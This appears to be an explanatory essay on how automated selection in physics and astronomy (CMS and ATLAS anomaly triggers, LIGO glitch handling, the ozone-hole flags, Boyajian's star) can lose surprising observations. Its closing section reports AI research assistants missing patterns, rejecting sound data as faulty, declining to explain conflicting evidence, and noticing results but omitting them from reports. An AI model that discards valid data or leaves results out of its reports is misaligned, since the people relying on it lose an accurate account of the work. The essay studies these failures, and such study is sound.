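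CICADA has limitations too. It does not detect how energy is distributed among the 16 towers within a region. Muons deposit little energy in the calorimeters, so AXOL1TL could flag a collision with an odd combination of muons that CICADA misses. Running both is therefore better than running either alone, but neither receives data from the inner detector, which tracks charged particles. The Level-1 trigger will receive tracks only after CMS upgrades it for the high-luminosity version of the collider, which should begin taking data in 2030.

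The student also depends on known physics. Zero-bias data contain very few collisions with high scores, so the designers add examples known to score high, a technique called outlier exposure. *Distilling Normalizing Flows for Real-Time Anomaly Detection at the LHC* (Tahseen, Clarke Hall and colleagues, 2026) classes CICADA among the methods that train the student partly on signals. Vami's statement that no signal hypothesis enters either trigger at any stage, because both networks train on zero-bias data, is therefore true of CICADA's teacher but not entirely of its student. The student may predict the teacher's score well for collisions like its examples and badly for others. If it scores an unfamiliar collision too low, CICADA will miss something the teacher would have caught.

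On simulated signals, the student did better than the teacher. Kennedy attributes this to the teacher being "too good" at rebuilding events, a familiar problem with autoencoders, which can learn to rebuild anomalies too. Most of the student's AUC values were above 0.99, but the simulated signals were ones physicists had already imagined. A study with public CMS data had a similar limitation. It used top-quark pairs that decayed in one way as the high-scoring examples and tested the students on pairs that decayed in other ways.

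Tahseen and colleagues offer a way to avoid such examples. They also train small student networks to imitate a large one, but give more weight in training to the ordinary collisions that the large network rates as rare. The students' AUCs were within about 1% of the large network's.

### The 2024 record

The CMS Collaboration reports that the two algorithms selected more than four billion collisions in 2024, including almost 740 million that no other Level-1 algorithm would have kept. Each algorithm calculated its score in 50 to 80 nanoseconds. A new crossing can occur every 25 nanoseconds, so the hardware has to work on several crossings at once.

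CMS also published the counts for individual thresholds:

| Algorithm and threshold | Collisions selected | Unique events | Unique share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXOL1TL, medium | 4,216 million | 738 million | 17.5% |
| AXOL1TL, tight | 2,617 million | 318 million | 12.2% |
| AXOL1TL, very tight | 948 million | 48 million | 5.0% |
| CICADA, medium | 12.5 million | 2.2 million | 17.3% |
| CICADA, tight | 6.5 million | 0.7 million | 10.2% |
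| CICADA, very tight | 13.5 million | 3.5 million | 25.5% |

Nearly the whole record comes from AXOL1TL, because CICADA's counts cover less than 2% as much collision data. CICADA's very tight threshold appears to have selected more events than its tight one. The two counts cover different amounts of data, but the very tight threshold had the higher rate even after adjusting for this, so its setting or the beam conditions probably differed for part of the time. This makes its high unique share hard to interpret.

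At AXOL1TL's medium threshold, about one in six of the collisions it selected was unique, meaning that no other trigger in the CMS menu would have kept it. A unique collision need not be surprising or contain new physics.

The unique share falls as AXOL1TL's threshold rises. The existing menu already keeps 95% of the highest-scoring collisions, so the new coverage comes mainly from collisions with moderate anomaly scores. If CMS ever had to save capacity by raising the threshold from medium to very tight, AXOL1TL would select 78% fewer collisions overall and 94% fewer unique events.

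Vami reports that the unique events used less than 1% of the Level-1 rate, so they displaced very little other data. Because the Level-1 trigger passes only about 0.3% of all crossings, the anomaly triggers rescued fewer than one in 30,000 of the crossings that the rest of the menu rejected. A random trigger with the same capacity would rescue the same number, so the benefit depends entirely on whether the learned score chooses better crossings than random selection would.

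The records of many of the unique events are probably also incomplete. Gandrakota reported in 2024 that CMS kept only a reduced record, through scouting, of collisions above the "nominal" threshold and processed those above the very tight threshold in full. If "nominal" is what CMS now calls medium, and this arrangement lasted all year, full data may exist for only about 48 million of the 738 million unique events.

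### Finding known particles

The CMS Collaboration checked whether AXOL1TL's score responds to real physics using collisions that produced two muons. When a particle decays into two muons, their combined mass equals the particle's mass. J/psi decays therefore produce a peak near 3.1 GeV, and Z boson decays produce one near 91 GeV. AXOL1TL doesn't calculate this mass and wasn't given examples of either particle, but both peaks appear clearly in the data it selected. The Z peak is also larger, relative to the rest of the data, than in zero-bias data.

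Random data also contain J/psi and Z particles, so the important result is the larger Z peak. It shows that the score responds to more than noise or detector faults. Otherwise, Z bosons would be no more common among the selected collisions than in a random sample.

The test doesn't show that the score can find something unknown. The Z is both rarer and more energetic than the J/psi, so the comparison doesn't show whether the score favors rare collisions or energetic ones. A useful further test would look for something known that is rare but has little energy and few particles. AXOL1TL also receives muons as inputs, and the existing menu includes muon algorithms because physicists already know muons are useful.

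CICADA has passed a similar test. Kennedy reports that, in zero-bias data, high CICADA scores picked out collisions containing top quarks. Top quarks are heavy and usually produce several jets, so this test has the same limitation. Discussing AXOL1TL's results, Vami says the algorithm concentrates on "exactly the events a physicist would consider interesting". That is reassuring about the hardware and the training, but a trigger for surprises should also keep events that physicists would not have thought interesting.

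### How much of an unknown signal would survive

Tahseen and colleagues measured how much of a signal an anomaly score keeps when the threshold is very strict. They used simulated collisions containing an energetic electron or muon, with four hypothetical new particles as signals. Their method uses a normalizing flow, not the kind of autoencoder that CMS used in 2024.

The large network and its students look good overall, with AUC values from 0.76 to 0.90. But at a threshold that let through one background collision in 100,000, they kept only 0.03% to 1.5% of the signals. If a new particle appeared in 10,000 collisions, the filter would keep between 3 and 150 of them.

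Random selection at the same rate would keep 0.001% of any signal, or a tenth of one collision on average. The learned scores kept 30 to 1,500 times as much, but still lost at least 98.5% of every signal. Such scores would help with a particle that appears in many collisions, but hardly at all with a surprising event that happens only once.

The AUC was also a poor predictor of how much signal a flow would keep. For a particle that decays into four electrons or muons, the new flow had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for an earlier flow, but it kept 1.5% of the signal while the earlier flow kept 3.8%. Tahseen and colleagues warn that such small percentages vary considerably with training and sample size.

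### Biases, drift and the missing search

The CMS Collaboration acknowledges that both of its anomaly triggers favor collisions with many particles, high H_T or large missing momentum. Other triggers on the menu usually keep those collisions already. Complexity bias in autoencoders would produce much the same preference. This preference also fits the falling unique share in the 2024 counts.

The events unique to AXOL1TL and CICADA come from lower energies because an existing algorithm accepts every collision above a certain H_T. An object-based menu is weakest at these lower energies, and the anomaly triggers do extend its reach there, but they probably still favor the more crowded collisions. If a new particle produced a sparse, low-energy collision, the menu could reject it for having too little energy, and the anomaly triggers could reject it for looking too simple.

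Both networks select events less predictably when beam and detector conditions drift from those in their training data. If pileup increases or part of the calorimeter responds differently, ordinary collisions can receive higher or lower scores. Kennedy reports that CICADA's rate varied by up to about 20% with pileup and calorimeter corrections, and that updates for 2025 made it more robust. CMS controls the rates and monitors the scores continuously, and has to retrain the networks periodically.

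A stable rate protects the trigger's capacity but does not ensure that the trigger keeps selecting the same kinds of collision. Retraining corrects for drift by updating what the network treats as ordinary, which may change the unusual collisions it can detect. CMS software can reproduce the trigger hardware's scores, so physicists can run any simulated signal through an old version of the network and calculate how much of it that version would have kept, a check they could not make on a human selector.

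CMS has not yet drawn physics conclusions from the unique events. In August 2026, the collaboration wrote that doing so would require further analysis of large samples, because physicists cannot establish a new particle from individual collisions. On November 20, 2026, CMS's *Should we look elsewhere for new physics?* described dedicated analyses as "underway" and gave no results. More than a year and a half after the 2024 run ended, CMS has shown that the triggers can collect collisions it would otherwise have lost, but it has not shown that any of those collisions matter.

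In these searches, the selection itself can create a false signal. If the score favored a particular combined mass, ordinary collisions could cluster at that mass and look like a new particle. Gandrakota checked the masses of pairs of jets, muons and photons in the 2024 data and saw no sign of this.

### GELATO at ATLAS

ATLAS, the collider's other large general-purpose detector, has deployed an anomaly trigger called GELATO. Giacalone describes its two stages. Level 1 uses a variational autoencoder trained with a second network that scores how realistic the rebuilt collisions are. The hardware runs only the encoder, as in the 2024 version of AXOL1TL. In the software stage, a simpler autoencoder processes the collisions that pass Level 1, using the more detailed information available there.

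ATLAS trained both networks on "enhanced-bias" data from 2024, which contains a higher proportion of energetic collisions than a random sample would. This provides more examples of the collisions that are hardest to separate from new physics. But if the training doesn't correct for the enrichment, GELATO will underestimate how unusual energetic collisions are. It could then select different collisions than the CMS triggers do, which would help the two experiments avoid missing the same events.

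GELATO has so far accepted only 1 collision a second at Level 1 and 0.1 a second after the software stage. ATLAS is aiming for 500 and 10 a second. At the current rates, GELATO displaces hardly any other data, but it also has little chance of catching something rare.

The two stages could discard some surprising collisions, because both networks would have to flag a collision as unusual for it to be kept. At the target rates, the second stage would discard 98% of what the first had selected. If each network kept 20% of some signal and their errors were independent, 4% of it would survive. If both tended to miss the same collisions, more would survive, but the losses would be concentrated in one kind of collision. CMS instead sends many of its anomalous collisions to scouting, which keeps more of them but in less detail.

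### A trigger that adjusts its own thresholds

A trigger with fixed thresholds becomes less efficient as a run goes on. The beams lose protons, so pileup falls, and H_T and the anomaly scores tend to fall with it. Fewer collisions pass, including fewer interesting ones, and part of the trigger's capacity goes unused. *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (Emami, Tosciri and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that corrects this automatically.

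The simplest version is a feedback loop, like a thermostat. After each batch of collisions, the software compares the rate with a target of 100,000 a second, then lowers the threshold if the rate is too low or raises it if the rate is too high. In simulations, this increased the number of signal collisions kept over a run by up to about 70%.

Emami and colleagues also tested the loop on two million zero-bias collisions that CMS recorded during a 16-hour run in 2016. The software adjusted the threshold roughly every ten minutes. It kept the rate stable and increased the yield of simulated signals by up to 25%. This version reduces the risk of discarding surprising collisions because it uses capacity that a fixed threshold would leave idle.

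A more ambitious version divides the capacity between an H_T trigger and an anomaly trigger. It chooses the thresholds that minimize a cost:

C = |r − r₀| / 4 kHz + (1 − ε) / 0.05

Here r is the total rate, r₀ is the target rate, and ε is the share of known signals that the trigger keeps. These signals are simulated top-quark pairs and the exotic decay of the Higgs boson to four bottom quarks. Exceeding the target rate by 4 kHz carries the same penalty as losing five percentage points of the known signals.

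This formula gives no value to unknown signals. If moving capacity from the anomaly trigger to the H_T trigger raised ε by one percentage point, the cost would fall by 0.2, no matter how many unknown signals were lost. The software could gradually narrow the search while every measure it tracks improved.

Emami and colleagues offer a remedy in another version of the formula, which reserves capacity for exploration. It aims for 50 kHz of collisions that only the anomaly trigger selects, and for keeping 90% of top-quark pairs. The 50 kHz is not guaranteed, since the formula penalizes a 16 kHz shortfall only as much as missing the total rate by 4 kHz. But it does give unexpected collisions a value that does not depend on any known signal.

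A third version shows how that protection could disappear. It accounts for the computing power needed to process each selected collision and assumes that a collision from the anomaly trigger takes four times as much as one that only the H_T trigger selects. The software then came to rely mainly on the H_T trigger. This was a good trade by the standard the software was using, because it lost no significant share of the known signals, but nobody could tell from that result what had happened to unknown ones.

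The proposal is still a proof of concept, with two simplified triggers instead of a full menu. Emami and colleagues leave open how people would intervene and how the experiment would keep track of the changing settings. Physicists would need a record of which threshold applied to each collision to calculate what the trigger missed.

### Scouting

Scouting reduces losses by storing less about each collision. A scouting record takes up about 10 kilobytes, compared with about a megabyte for a full one (Musich, 2024, *Description and performance of the current CMS trigger*). CMS can therefore use lower thresholds, and has less need to predict which collisions will be interesting.

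A surprise that appears only in the raw signals, such as a strange track that the reconstruction software didn't recognize, will probably be lost. But this loss is easier to anticipate than the loss caused by a learned score, because the experiment decides beforehand which quantities to save and treats every collision the same way.

Physicists can also combine scouting with learned selection. Vami describes a CMS search in scouting data for particles that decay into two muons, in which a classifier looks for unusual activity in the rest of the collision. Because the classifier runs on stored records, physicists can change and rerun it if they later suspect that it missed something.

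Ordinary scouting begins only after the Level-1 trigger has accepted a collision, so it can't recover what that trigger rejects. CMS is also testing Level-1 scouting, which records the trigger's coarse measurements whether or not the trigger accepts the collision. *Performance of CMS Level-1 Trigger Data Scouting during LHC Run 3* (Giorgetti, 2024) presents almost four hours of such data from May 2024. One stream kept every bunch crossing with at least two central jets above 30 GeV, which could help physicists look for light new particles.

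These records are not filtered by the Level-1 trigger, but they still have its poor resolution. The jet energies showed an artificial peak where calorimeter towers had reached their maximum reading, and calibration errors produced several bumps at low energies. A new particle would also appear as a bump, though in the combined mass of two jets. Physicists would find it harder to tell from an artifact without the raw data.

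## Surprises that automatic checks flagged, blocked or missed

CMS has recorded hundreds of millions of collisions that only its anomaly triggers would have kept, but nobody knows yet whether any of them matters. In some older cases, scientists know that the observation was real and important and have described how automatic software handled it. Three of the best documented are the Antarctic ozone hole, the first detected collision of two neutron stars, and a star that dimmed in a way astronomers had not seen before.

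### The Antarctic ozone hole

Ozone in the upper atmosphere protects the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. Scientists measure the total amount overhead in Dobson units (DU). One unit equals a layer of pure ozone 0.01 millimeters thick at standard temperature and pressure, so 300 DU is a layer 3 millimeters thick.

In May 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen sharply. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since late 1978, and people wondered why NASA had not reported the loss first. The popular explanation is that NASA's software had thrown out the low readings as errors. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recalls asking colleagues about this story at conferences, but nobody could supply any facts, and he then found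 it in a German newspaper. Statisticians' version of the story blamed robust statistics, methods that limit the influence of extreme values.

Pukelsheim wrote to NASA and published the reply from Richard McPeters, who headed the team that processed the ozone data. McPeters called the story a myth and traced it to a television interview with a colleague who was not directly involved in the processing. The satellite's ozone-mapping instrument, TOMS, made about 50 million measurements a year, and transmission errors and instrument effects spoiled a few. Nobody had reliably measured ozone below 180 DU before 1983, so the software flagged any lower reading as possibly wrong but did not delete it.

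In July 1984, the team was processing data from October 1983 when the number of these flags jumped. A failing instrument could have caused this, so the team compared the readings with the only Antarctic ground measurements it had, from the station at the South Pole. The station reported 300 DU where the satellite showed less than 180. The station's figure was wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths, but the NASA team did not know this. Halley Bay's measurements would have supported the satellite's readings, but the British did not send them to the archive that NASA used.

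*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) reports that the South Pole station sent new data directly to the team in October 1984, and that these agreed with the satellite data. In December the team submitted a summary of its results to a conference to be held in Prague the following August. Farman's paper appeared between the submission and the conference.

Very little of this delay came from the flags. Slow computers and the lack of digital data links had put the processing about nine months behind. The faulty ground data then added about four months, and the team waited another eight between submitting the summary and presenting it. The flags probably saved time, since the jump in their number alerted the team. The fixed limit also had an advantage over a novelty score calculated from each scene, which could have rated low ozone as less and less unusual as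 the hole spread across the continent.

The two accounts differ on the threshold and the reason for it. The 1990 letter describes a cutoff of 180 DU, chosen because lower values seemed implausible. According to the 2018 paper, the software converted ultraviolet light measurements into ozone amounts using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The totals in these profiles ran from 200 to 650 DU, and the software flagged values far outside this range because it could not calculate them reliably.

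The numbers may be compatible, since the programmers may have counted 180 DU as far below 200. But how the team could recover the data depended on the reason for the flags. If low values had only seemed implausible, the team could have ignored the flags and used the readings. If the algorithm had no suitable profile, the readings themselves were doubtful and the team had to recalculate them. Bhartia and McPeters report that the team did so by extending the trend between the 200 and 250 DU profiles to lower totals. The resulting maps showed the right pattern, though their values were somewhat inaccurate. This kind of repair is possible only if the original light measurements survive along with the ozone values calculated from them.

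Farman remembered NASA's part less favorably. A reader's comment on *What did NASA know?*, a 2017 blog post by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, quotes an interview in which Farman said that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data but "no-one was looking at it". The NASA scientists say they found the problem "within hours" of processing the data, but they published that claim 34 years after the event, and it defends their own work against the popular story. Farman agreed that NASA had not deleted the low values, and he thought NASA knew about them by roughly January 1985, before his own paper came out. The two sides therefore disagree about how quickly people noticed the flags.

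Gavin Schmidt mainly blames poor communication between research groups. In October 1983, Farman's colleague Jonathan Shanklin wrote to a NASA center, reporting values around 200 DU at Halley Bay and asking whether satellites could confirm them. That center did not run the satellite instruments, and there is no record that the letter reached the people who did. Bhartia and McPeters point out that they had not yet processed the relevant data, and that the letter alone would not have surprised them because satellites had occasionally shown values near 200 DU over Antarctica since 1970. But if they had known of the letter the following summer, they would have had data from one ground station that supported the satellite readings as well as from one that contradicted them.

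Scientists' expectations also mattered. Before the discovery, they thought industrial chemicals would reduce total ozone worldwide by only about 1% per decade. At a 1984 conference, a Japanese researcher had reported unusually low ozone over another Antarctic station, but few people took notice, even though no software had blocked the data.

### A neutron-star merger hidden by a glitch

LIGO's two detectors, in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, measure the tiny stretching of space by gravitational waves. On August 17, 2017, they recorded waves from two neutron stars spiraling into each other (GW170817). The signal was strongest at Livingston, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 26.4, compared with 18.8 at Hanford and only 2 at Virgo, a detector in Italy. But the software that searched the data as they arrived registered the event only at Hanford.

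Pankow, Chatziioannou and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigation of the instrumental noise transient in gravitational-wave data surrounding GW170817*, explain how a noise burst prevented the search software from registering an event at LIGO's Livingston detector. About 1.1 seconds before the stars merged, the burst, which physicists call a glitch, overloaded a converter in the detector's control system. Physicists do not know what caused it, though similar overloads happen every few hours in each LIGO detector. Virgo's data also arrived late, according to the discovery paper, *GW170817* (2017), so the first alert used data from only one detector.

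Fortunately, Hanford's signal was convincing by itself. In *LIGO/Virgo G298048*, a notice sent to astronomers that day, Essick (2017) estimated that noise at Hanford would produce a similar signal only about once in 10,000 years. The signal also coincided with a gamma-ray burst that the Fermi space telescope had detected. When people inspected the Livingston data, they could see both the glitch and the signal.

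LIGO had stored the data, so physicists could repair them. The recorded measurement s(t) is a sum of three parts:

s(t) = n(t) + h(t) + g(t)

Here n is the usual background noise, h is the gravitational wave and g is the glitch. The quickest repair, called gating, smoothly reduces the data to zero around the glitch. The physicists set 0.2 seconds of data to zero and tapered the data for half a second on either side. This also removed part of the wave, but signals from merging neutron stars last from seconds to minutes, so enough remained for the analysis.

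Five hours and 14 minutes after the merger, Singer (2017) reported in another notice titled *LIGO/Virgo G298048* that a new search of the stored data had found the event in both LIGO detectors. With Livingston's data, the physicists could narrow the source's position to 190 square degrees of sky, and adding Virgo's reduced this to 31. Astronomers then found the collision's light, which was likely to fade within hours to days. They could have missed it after a longer delay, even though the gravitational-wave data were safe.

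For detailed measurements, the physicists used a slower method called BayesWave, designed to subtract only the glitch. It represents the data as a sum of short waves called wavelets, each described by five numbers. A real gravitational wave passes through every detector, so a single set of wavelets can describe it everywhere, with four extra numbers for its direction and polarization. A set of 20 wavelets therefore takes 104 numbers (5 × 20 + 4), while unrelated glitches in two detectors take 200 because each needs its own set. If both explanations fit equally well, the method favors the one with fewer numbers, so it treats matching patterns as a wave. It treats patterns that appear in only one detector as glitches and subtracts them.

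Pankow and colleagues tested this by adding simulated signals to real data that contained glitches, some louder than the one in 2017. After subtracting the glitches, they recovered the properties of the simulated stars without noticeable bias.

Unlike the ozone hole, GW170817 was a kind of event that physicists had predicted. They were searching for neutron-star mergers using calculated examples of the waves these should produce. When the Hanford data matched one of the examples, they knew when to look in the damaged Livingston data, which helped them recover the event. An unpredicted kind of wave would not have matched the examples, so people would have had less reason to inspect the damaged data.

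The search software has since improved. *Improving the Detection of Gravitational-Wave Signals in Real Time* (2025) gives an expected time of at most 20 seconds after a merger for searches in the most recent observing run. A search for the early part of the signal could have found GW170817 about 12 seconds before the merger, and therefore before the glitch. Software can also now gate glitches automatically by cutting out sudden, strong disturbances. It might also cut an unexpected burst of real waves that looks like a glitch, but physicists can undo the cut as long as LIGO keeps the original data.

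### Automated vetting of gravitational-wave events

Overlaps between signals and glitches are common. During LIGO's third observing run, which ended in March 2020, a detector typically had about one glitch a minute. Analyzing a typical black-hole merger uses eight seconds of data. If glitches occur at random, the chance of at least one in that time is 1 − e^(−8/60), or about 12%. With three detectors, the chance that at least one has a glitch is about one in three. People used to check every candidate by hand, but that takes too long as detections become more frequent.

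Davis, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid data quality investigations of gravitational-wave events*, tested software that runs many of these checks automatically. They used 79 candidates from the third run, including some that LIGO and its partners later withdrew. Counting each working detector separately gave 204 cases, and the researchers found problems in 52 by hand. The software flagged 50 of those 52, or 96%. It also flagged 37 of the 152 cases where people had found no problems, a false alarm rate of 24%.

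The 96% figure is encouraging, but it measures how well the software finds bad data, not how well it avoids mistaking real events for bad data. With only 52 problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 87% to over 99%. The human standard is also uncertain, because experts often disagree when judging data by eye.

The false alarms are the greater concern for surprising observations. A candidate usually involves several detectors, and an alarm at any one of them flags it. If each of three clean detectors has an independent 24% chance of a false alarm, only about 44% of clean candidates pass. Davis and colleagues found a similar figure, 41%. Stricter settings would reduce false alarms, but at a 10% false alarm rate the software finds fewer than 75% of the problems.

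The researchers therefore recommend keeping people involved for now. In their simulation of a mixed system, the software approved 24% of candidates on its own and sent the rest to a person, who overruled the software in 45% of the cases it had flagged. Automatically withdrawing every flagged candidate would have removed many good ones.

Davis and colleagues also warn that fully automatic decisions would have to allow for new phenomena, such as overlapping events or waves that conflict with general relativity. This will be difficult because false candidates are much more likely than real ones to appear to have unusual properties. That gives vetters good reason to distrust strange candidates, but a real surprise would look strange too. The test can't show how the software would treat such a surprise, because it used only candidates that search programs had already found.

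### Boyajian's star

NASA's Kepler space telescope measured the brightness of more than 150,000 stars, mostly every 30 minutes, for four years. Its main purpose was to find planets. A planet that passes in front of its star blocks some of the light at regular intervals, so planet-finding software looks for small dips that repeat. Combining many dips makes even a faint signal stand out from the noise.

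*Planet Hunters X. KIC 8462852* (Boyajian, LaCourse and colleagues, 2015) describes a star that dimmed by about 16%, 21% and 8% in three separate dips, and by much less in several others. A planet the size of Jupiter blocks only about 1% of a typical star's light. In the 16% dip, the star faded for almost a week and then recovered in a couple of days. The dips varied in shape and length and had no clear period, so a search for regular repetition would not be expected to select them, despite their size.

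Volunteers found the star through Planet Hunters, a website where members of the public look through 30-day sections of Kepler's measurements. Their main task was to find planets, but the site also had a discussion board for anything odd. In the first set of data, the star dimmed by only 0.5% over four days, a dip that volunteers described as "bizarre" and a "giant transit". They kept discussing the star as new data arrived and eventually referred it to professional astronomers.

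Tabetha Boyajian, who managed the project, at first suspected an error in the data. Her team checked the original measurements, compared the star with its neighbors, and looked for cosmic rays, faulty detector columns and light leaking from other sources. None of these explained the dips. Later observations suggested that ordinary dust was passing in front of the star.

In Scientific American's *Computers Would Never Have Found "Alien Superstructure" Star*, Boyajian said that a computer algorithm would not have picked out the star. This is probably true of the searches running at the time. The scientific paper claims only that "most searches" for planets, paired stars or pulsating stars would have missed it. Later searches show that the headline's much broader claim is wrong.

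Boyajian's team wrote a simple search for similar stars. It selected any star that dimmed by more than 10% for at least five measurements in a row, or about two and a half hours, whether or not the dip repeated. The search returned more than a thousand stars, but nearly all were eclipsing pairs, stars with large dark spots, or artifacts. *The Ĝ Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. IV* (2015) describes the search slightly differently, with a minimum of one and a half hours, and confirms that KIC 8462852 was among the results.

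Two later studies used methods that did not specify what a dip looks like. *Systematic Serendipity* (Giles and Walkowicz, 2018) described each star's brightness over a three-month period by 60 numbers and looked for stars whose numbers were far from any dense group. The method marked Boyajian's star as an outlier in the two periods with large dips and as ordinary in two quiet periods. *A method for finding anomalous astronomical light curves and their analogs* (Martínez-Galarza, Bianco and colleagues, 2020) used a random forest to score how little each star resembled the others. Boyajian's star scored in the top 7%.

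| Search | What it selected | Size of the list containing the star |
|---|---|---|
| Boyajian and colleagues | Dips of over 10%, regular or not | Over 1,000 |
| Giles and Walkowicz | Stars outside dense groups, in the last period tested | 5,750 |
| Martínez-Galarza and colleagues | Stars with a high random-forest score, in the same period | Up to about 10,300 |

All three searches could have led to Boyajian's star, but only after a person had looked through the list. Ordinary variable stars fill much of the random forest's ranking, and many typically score higher than Boyajian's star. If the telescope could have sent only the top 1% of measurements by that score, it would probably have left out Boyajian's star.

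The handwritten rule produced the shortest list, but the team that wrote it already knew what they were looking for. The other two teams also knew about the star and used it to check their methods, so neither test was blind. The searches show that software could have brought the star to people's attention, but not that astronomers would have chosen suitable software without the volunteers' discovery.

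The discovery led to dedicated searches. *A Search for Analogs of KIC 8462852 (Boyajian's Star)* (Schmidt, 2021) extended an earlier search, which had produced 21 candidates, to just over a quarter of the sky. *A Systematic Search for Main-Sequence Dipper Stars Using the Zwicky Transient Facility* (Tzanidakis, Davenport and colleagues, 2025) covered measurements of 63 million stars and found 81 new candidates.

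The researchers' software scored stars by the depth and length of their dips, the number of measurements during each dip, and how closely its shape followed a bell curve, which produced 57,729 candidates. When they examined a sample of high and low scorers more closely, about 90% were false, mostly because of instrument effects. They discarded candidates that were suspiciously close together in time and position, then inspected the remaining 21,607 by eye and kept only about one in 270.

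Tzanidakis and colleagues also tested the software by planting 100,000 simulated dips. It found almost all dips that lasted more than 50 days and dimmed the star by over 40%, but only 20% to 60% of dips that lasted about ten days or less. A search designed to find stars like Boyajian's star would therefore often miss individual dips like that star's, which last days and block around 20% of the light. The shape score also slightly penalizes asymmetric dips, such as the star's 16% dip. To remove artifacts, the team ignored every dip, including any real dips, on nights when more than 10,000 stars appeared to dim.

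People also miss things. *The Robots are Coming* (2026), a review of AI in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, cites the star as a reason to wonder how many other anomalies people have overlooked in large data sets. Volunteers could look through all of Kepler's stars but not through 63 million stars.

### The cases nobody can tell

Scientists could recover all three observations because NASA had kept the flagged ozone readings, LIGO had stored the data around the glitch, and Kepler's measurements were in an archive. These cases don't show how often surprises survive automatic selection, because scientists can write case histories only about the observations that survive. A filter that deletes 1% of surprising observations and one that deletes 90% would both leave case histories like these. Collecting more of them would not remove this survivorship bias.

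Researchers can discover a deletion if another instrument recorded the same thing. If NASA really had deleted its low ozone readings, Farman's measurements would have revealed the loss. This works best for large or lasting phenomena that several groups observe. No other instrument records a collision that the Level-1 trigger rejects, and probably none would record a brief event on Europa. Boyajian's star was nearly such a case, because an earlier sky survey had recorded nothing unusual about it, and about 700 measurements from a century of photographic plates were too sparse and imprecise to reveal short dips.

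Kepler discarded far more data than the planet-finding software passed over. Giles and Walkowicz note that its field of view contained roughly half a million sufficiently bright stars, and that the telescope sent data to Earth for only about 30% of them. Planners had chosen these in advance, mainly as good places to look for planets. If stars like Boyajian's were equally common among the other 350,000, there would have been about two more. That estimate is unreliable because it rests on a single discovery and the unselected stars were of different kinds, so the real number could be zero or ten. Kepler never sent those measurements to Earth, so nobody can check them for similar stars.

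## How AI research assistants treat results that do not fit

Nobody can recheck the stars that Kepler left out, but when an AI research assistant drops a result from its report, the data files, code and logs often remain on disk, where anyone who suspects a mistake can open them. The omission is therefore more like a low place in the transmission queue than a rejection by the Level-1 trigger.

A language model can process only a certain amount of text at once, called its context, so an agent on a long project works partly from summaries of its own earlier steps. The people who receive its report also have little time to read it. In *AGON*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe Agon, a system in which groups of agents plan, run and check experiments. One robotics project went through 146 rounds and produced a 912-line log and 105 audit reports, so a result could be recorded there and never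 read.

An AI research assistant can fail to examine a surprising result, discard it as bad data, explain it away, or accept it but leave it out of the report. It matters whether the assistant missed the result or noticed it and did not report it, because an instruction to report everything odd will not help an assistant that never made the plot that would have revealed the result. The record of the assistant's steps often shows which happened, though its written reasoning may not include everything that influenced its answer.

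The newest models tested on this question are Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Both came out before the strongest models of December 2026, and several experiments used models from 2025 or earlier.

### Data the assistant never looks at

*Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025), a blog post, describes an exercise in which Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher hid a picture of a gorilla in a data set. Students received two files with the daily step counts and body mass index of 1,786 people, and anyone who plotted one quantity against the other would see the gorilla. Of 164 students, 119 received three hypotheses to test, such as whether women and men differed in their average number of steps. The other 45 were told only to examine the data and say what they noticed. The students with hypotheses were much less likely to find the gorilla.

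Yanai and Lercher concluded that a hypothesis can be a liability. Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, agreed that this is true of bad hypotheses but rejected it as a general lesson. Yanai and Lercher's exercise does support the narrower conclusion that people with a definite task may skip a simple step the task does not require.

The blog's author gave the students' open instruction to ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both wrote code that plotted steps against body mass index, then reported averages and correlations without mentioning anything odd. When the author uploaded an image of the plot, ChatGPT wrote that the points seemed to form "an artistic pattern". Claude pointed out curves, lines and gaps and warned that the data were probably artificial, but neither model mentioned a gorilla.

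A scientist would still have needed Claude's warning, because artificial data would invalidate the whole analysis. The models apparently failed to notice the pattern at first because they had produced the plot without examining it as an image, and the software around them was part of the cause. The test is nearly two years old, used one conversation per model, and left out the version with hypotheses, so it cannot show whether a narrow task affects language models as it affected the students.

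An agent can also miss a result by asking the wrong questions. *Capture the Flag* (2023) describes how researchers planted patterns, or "flags", in data given to agents based on models such as GPT-3.5, much as engineers plant signals to test an instrument's filter. One agent asked a few broad questions, answered them with code, and followed up on whatever looked interesting. It found patterns visible at a high level but could easily miss an anomaly that lasted a single day, because no broad question led to it. Current models ask better questions, but any search that begins with averages can miss a brief event that hardly changes those averages.

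### Sound data rejected as faulty

An assistant that does examine the data may still discard good data. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 203 tasks built on public life-science data sets. Some tasks contained a deliberate fault, such as contamination or mismatched labels, while others contained sound data. The instructions were the same in both cases, so they did not reveal whether the data had a fault.

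The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the much older GPT-4.1. Each model received eight sound data sets at the data-checking stage. In total, the models accepted only 19 of 64, or 30%. Claude Opus 5 accepted five of its eight. GPT-6 Astra accepted only one, although it had the highest overall score in the benchmark.

Each model was tested on only eight data sets, so its individual rate is very uncertain. Astra's true acceptance rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 53%, and Opus's from about 24% to 91%. The rates also don't separate outright rejection from other errors, because Huang and colleagues took away credit for unsupported alarms and invented defects too. An alarm that leaves the data in the analysis doesn't filter anything out unless a later agent removes the data that the first one questioned.

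The benchmark also tested how agents respond to evidence that conflicts with their expectations. Each agent first stated what it expected to find. The researchers then supplied evidence meant to contradict that expectation, and used only the cases where it did. Kimi K3 proposed a hypothesis from the evidence in 92% of these cases, while Astra declined to do so every time.

When an AI assistant declines to explain a surprising result, a reader can still learn that something did not fit. Across all the hypothesis tasks that counted, Astra declined 19 times and gave an explicit reason based on the evidence in 14 of those cases. Astra was not always this cautious, since it followed the conflicting evidence in a separate set of tasks about nuclear decay.

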